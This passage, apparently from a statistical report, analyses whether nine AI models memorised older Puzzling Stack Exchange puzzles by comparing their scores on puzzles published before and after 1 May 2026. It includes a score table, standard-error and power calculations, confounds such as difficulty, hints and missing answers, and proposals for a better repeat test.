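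The final test has 255 puzzles: 200 drawn at random from the 9,508, plus all 56 new ones, one of which was already in the random draw. Of the 199 older puzzles, 163 date from 2020 or earlier and 36 from 2021 to April 2026.

Requiring an accepted answer probably made the new group a little easier. People had twelve years to solve a puzzle from 2014, but only days to solve one from late June 2026. Some of the hardest new puzzles would still have had no accepted answer when the archive was copied.

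### Which models the new puzzles are clean for

The eligibility rule requires a puzzle to be newer than a model's training cutoff plus a safety margin. Six of the nine models have stated cutoffs of 30 April 2026 or earlier, so they are eligible for puzzles published from 1 May, though without any guaranteed margin. Sharma and colleagues give June cutoffs for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7, so all three could have trained on the new puzzles.

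The margin varies a lot among the other six. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 for Haiku 4.5 and January 2026 for Opus 4.8, margins of nine months and three months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives 16 February 2026, about ten weeks before 1 May. Of the nine models, only Haiku 4.5 came out before 1 May, so only its release date guarantees that none of the 56 puzzles were in its training data.

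GPT-6.1 Sol, the best performer, came out on 29 September 2026, and OpenAI published its safety report as an addendum to the one for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's last data collection was on 6 August, more than three months after its listed cutoff. If GPT-6.1 Sol used some of the same data, it could have trained on the new puzzles too.

Such dates can be far apart, as they are for Grok. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives a pre-training cutoff of January 2026 for an earlier version. But SpaceXAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5*, which also covers the 4.6 update, says data collection continued as late as June and that the company keeps refining the model on newer data. An evaluator testing Grok 4.7 should therefore use its release date, in late September.

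### The scores

The models had no tools during the test, so they could not look up the answers. A program first compared each answer with a short reference answer, then a language model judged the ones that did not match exactly. Using a different judge changed no model's score by more than 1.6 points.

The last column below shows each drop divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the drop. These ratios were calculated for this report from the published percentages, using 163 older and 56 newer puzzles for every model.

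| Model | Stated cutoff | 2020 or earlier | From 1 May 2026 | Drop in points | Drop ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | by 30 April 2026 | 76.7% | 66.7% | 10.0 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 66.7% | 60.7% | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 63.6% | 56.0% | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K3 | by 30 April 2026 | 63.6% | 53.5% | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | 61.3% | 53.6% | 7.7 | 1.0 |
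| Grok 4.7 | June 2026 | 56.5% | 32.0% | 24.5 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | by 30 April 2026 | 54.9% | 36.5% | 18.4 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | 49.7% | 33.9% | 15.8 | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | 29.6% | 19.6% | 10.0 | 1.6 |

Only three drops are more than twice their standard error. Two of them are for Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5, which have June cutoffs and so may have trained on both groups of puzzles. Sharma and colleagues therefore say that these two drops cannot be attributed to exposure to the older puzzles. The three models with June cutoffs lost 15 points on average, and the other six lost 11. If memorisation caused the drops, the models with June cutoffs should have lost less, because only they could have trained on the new puzzles.

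The remaining large drop, of 18 points, is Sonnet 5's. Sharma and colleagues also tested that model on a larger sample from the archive, where it solved 52.6% of 749 puzzles from 2020 or earlier and 43.1% of 130 from 2021 to 2024. About half of the drop was therefore already present in puzzles published well over a year before the 1 May dividing line. The newer puzzles may be harder, or the older ones may have had more time to be copied around the web. Neither explanation would produce a sudden change at the cutoff.

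The models tend to fail on the same puzzles, so nine drops in the same direction are weaker evidence than nine independent drops would be. When GPT-6.1 Sol failed a puzzle, Opus 5.5 also failed it 73% of the time, compared with 28% overall. An unusually hard batch of 56 puzzles could have lowered all nine scores.

### The standard error of GPT-6.1 Sol's drop

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the puzzles in a test as a random sample from a much larger supply. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* puzzles, the standard error of its score is

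√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For GPT-6.1 Sol, this gives

- √(0.767 × 0.233/163) = 0.033, or 3.3 points, on the older puzzles
- √(0.667 × 0.333/56) = 0.063, or 6.3 points, on the newer ones.

The two groups contain different puzzles, so their errors are independent. To get the standard error of the difference, the evaluator squares the two errors, adds them and takes the square root:

√(0.033² + 0.063²) = 0.071, or 7.1 points.

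The 10-point drop is 1.4 times its standard error of 7.1 points. Its 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 7.1, which runs from a rise of 4 points to a drop of 24. GPT-6.1 Sol's true drop at the cutoff could therefore be zero or more than twice the measured drop.

These formulas give intervals that are slightly too narrow for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which stays reliable in small samples. The choice hardly matters for GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the 56 new puzzles, where the Wilson interval is 54% to 78% and the usual one is 54% to 79%. It would matter for a model that solved every puzzle, because the usual formula would then give a margin of error of zero.

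### How many puzzles a 10-point drop requires

An evaluator should work out before the test how large a drop it could detect. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that a real drop of that size would produce a statistically significant result four times out of five. To meet this standard, the drop must be about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for significance at the 5% level plus 0.84 for 80% power). Xiao and Cheng use the same multiple in their study of contamination.

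Puzzling-Bench had a standard error of 7.1 points, so it could reliably detect only drops of about 20 points or more in GPT-6.1 Sol's score. It had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a true drop of 10 points.

To detect a drop *d* between scores *p*₁ and *p*₂, each period needs

*n* = 2.8² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*d*²

puzzles. For GPT-6.1 Sol, that is 7.84 × (0.179 + 0.222)/0.01, or about 314. The site supplied 56 usable puzzles in two months, so collecting 314 would take about 11 months.

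The formula is for groups of equal size, but the evaluator can use as many older puzzles as the archive holds. With 2,000 of them, about 190 new ones would be enough, which cuts the wait to seven months. Testing the older puzzles would cost about $120 per model, at the roughly six cents per puzzle that Sharma and colleagues report. Saving that money by keeping only the present 163 would not be worthwhile, since the evaluator would then need more than 1,200 new puzzles, which would take almost four years to appear.

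Asking each puzzle several times also helps, because part of the error comes from luck in individual answers. When Sharma and colleagues gave the same 209 puzzles to GPT-6.1 Sol a second time with identical instructions, its total score barely changed, but its answers to about 22 puzzles switched between right and wrong. This suggests luck accounts for roughly 30% of the variance in its score. By Miller's method, averaging four answers to each puzzle would remove three-quarters of the variance due to luck. About 145 new puzzles, or five months' supply, would then be enough.

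*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) warns that the textbook formula is least reliable when it calls for a small sample, and recommends simulating the planned test instead. For puzzles, this means generating thousands of simulated results with the expected drop and counting how many are significant.

### What differed besides the date

Testing more puzzles would measure the drop more precisely but wouldn't explain it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for changes in difficulty or for reposted variants of older puzzles. All nine models solved a riddle about what begins eternity and ends time and space, to which the answer is the letter E. The riddle was in print long before the site existed, but a copy posted in May 2026 would have counted as new. Variants like this would raise the new group's scores and hide some of the effect of memorisation.

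The mix of puzzle types may also have changed. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 84% of the riddles in the test and 67% of the ciphers. If a fifth of a test's puzzles were changed from riddles to ciphers, the model's score would fall by about 3.5 points, even if its memorisation and skill stayed the same.

Posters often add hints when nobody can solve their puzzle. About 20% of the puzzles in the archive have hints, compared with 15% of the 254 new ones. Removing the hints lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score on hinted puzzles by 10.5 points, so a five-point difference in the share of hinted puzzles in the test set would explain only about half a point of the model's drop.

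Missing answers matter more for some models. Kimi K3 gave no usable answer to 26 of the 255 puzzles, mostly because it ran out of time, and its published score excludes them. Its score of 53.5% on the 56 new puzzles is possible only if 43 of them were counted, so 13 of the 26 missing answers were for new puzzles. Models tend to run out of time on the puzzles they find hardest. Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower Kimi's score on the new puzzles to 41% and raise its drop from 10 points to at least 17.

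A separate test on picture puzzles gives weak evidence about memorisation. A model that remembered an old puzzle might solve it even without its picture. With the pictures removed, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 25.5% of the puzzles from 2020 or earlier and 31.6% of the new ones, so it showed no sign of remembering the older ones. But the test had only 20 new puzzles, and the standard error of the difference is about 12 points.

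### Designing a better repeat

A repeat could use only puzzles posted from 1 October 2026, by which time all nine models had been released. The evaluator could then test all nine on the same puzzles, without a margin for errors in their stated cutoffs. The evaluator should still search for older versions of each puzzle and allow some time for puzzles to have circulated privately before they were posted.

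Developers replace models quickly, so a wait of five months or more may outlast the model being tested. Artificial Analysis (2026), a website that compares AI models, reports that OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol within a week. The evaluator should therefore test models on each month's puzzles as they appear. Including picture puzzles would shorten the wait, since Puzzling Stack Exchange supplied 254 puzzles of all kinds in two months. But many picture puzzles also have pictures as answers, which makes them harder to grade.

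The evaluator could also use each model's own cutoff. Haiku 4.5's data ended in July 2025, so a test of that model could already include puzzles from August 2025 onwards. The archive holds roughly 1,000 such puzzles before the image and length filters.

To separate memorisation from difficulty, the repeat needs a clean comparison model of similar ability. Xiao and Cheng found that grouping models by cutoff gave a stable estimate of contamination only when the clean and contaminated groups overlapped in ability. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 are a promising pair, with overall scores of 62.9% and 66.1%. The puzzles from May and June 2026 are clean for Opus 4.8 by its stated cutoff but possibly contaminated for Opus 5.5, and those from October onwards are clean for both. If Opus 5.5's score fell more than Opus 4.8's from the earlier puzzles to the later ones, memorisation would be a likely cause.

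Both models would have to run under the same conditions. Sharma and colleagues let Opus 4.8 reason without limit, ran Opus 5.5 at medium effort, and used different software for each. Even under the same conditions, the comparison would cover only puzzles posted shortly before Opus 5.5's cutoff. Riddles from 2014 to 2020 have had far longer to spread online, but every model in the test could have trained on them, so none can serve as a baseline known not to have seen them.
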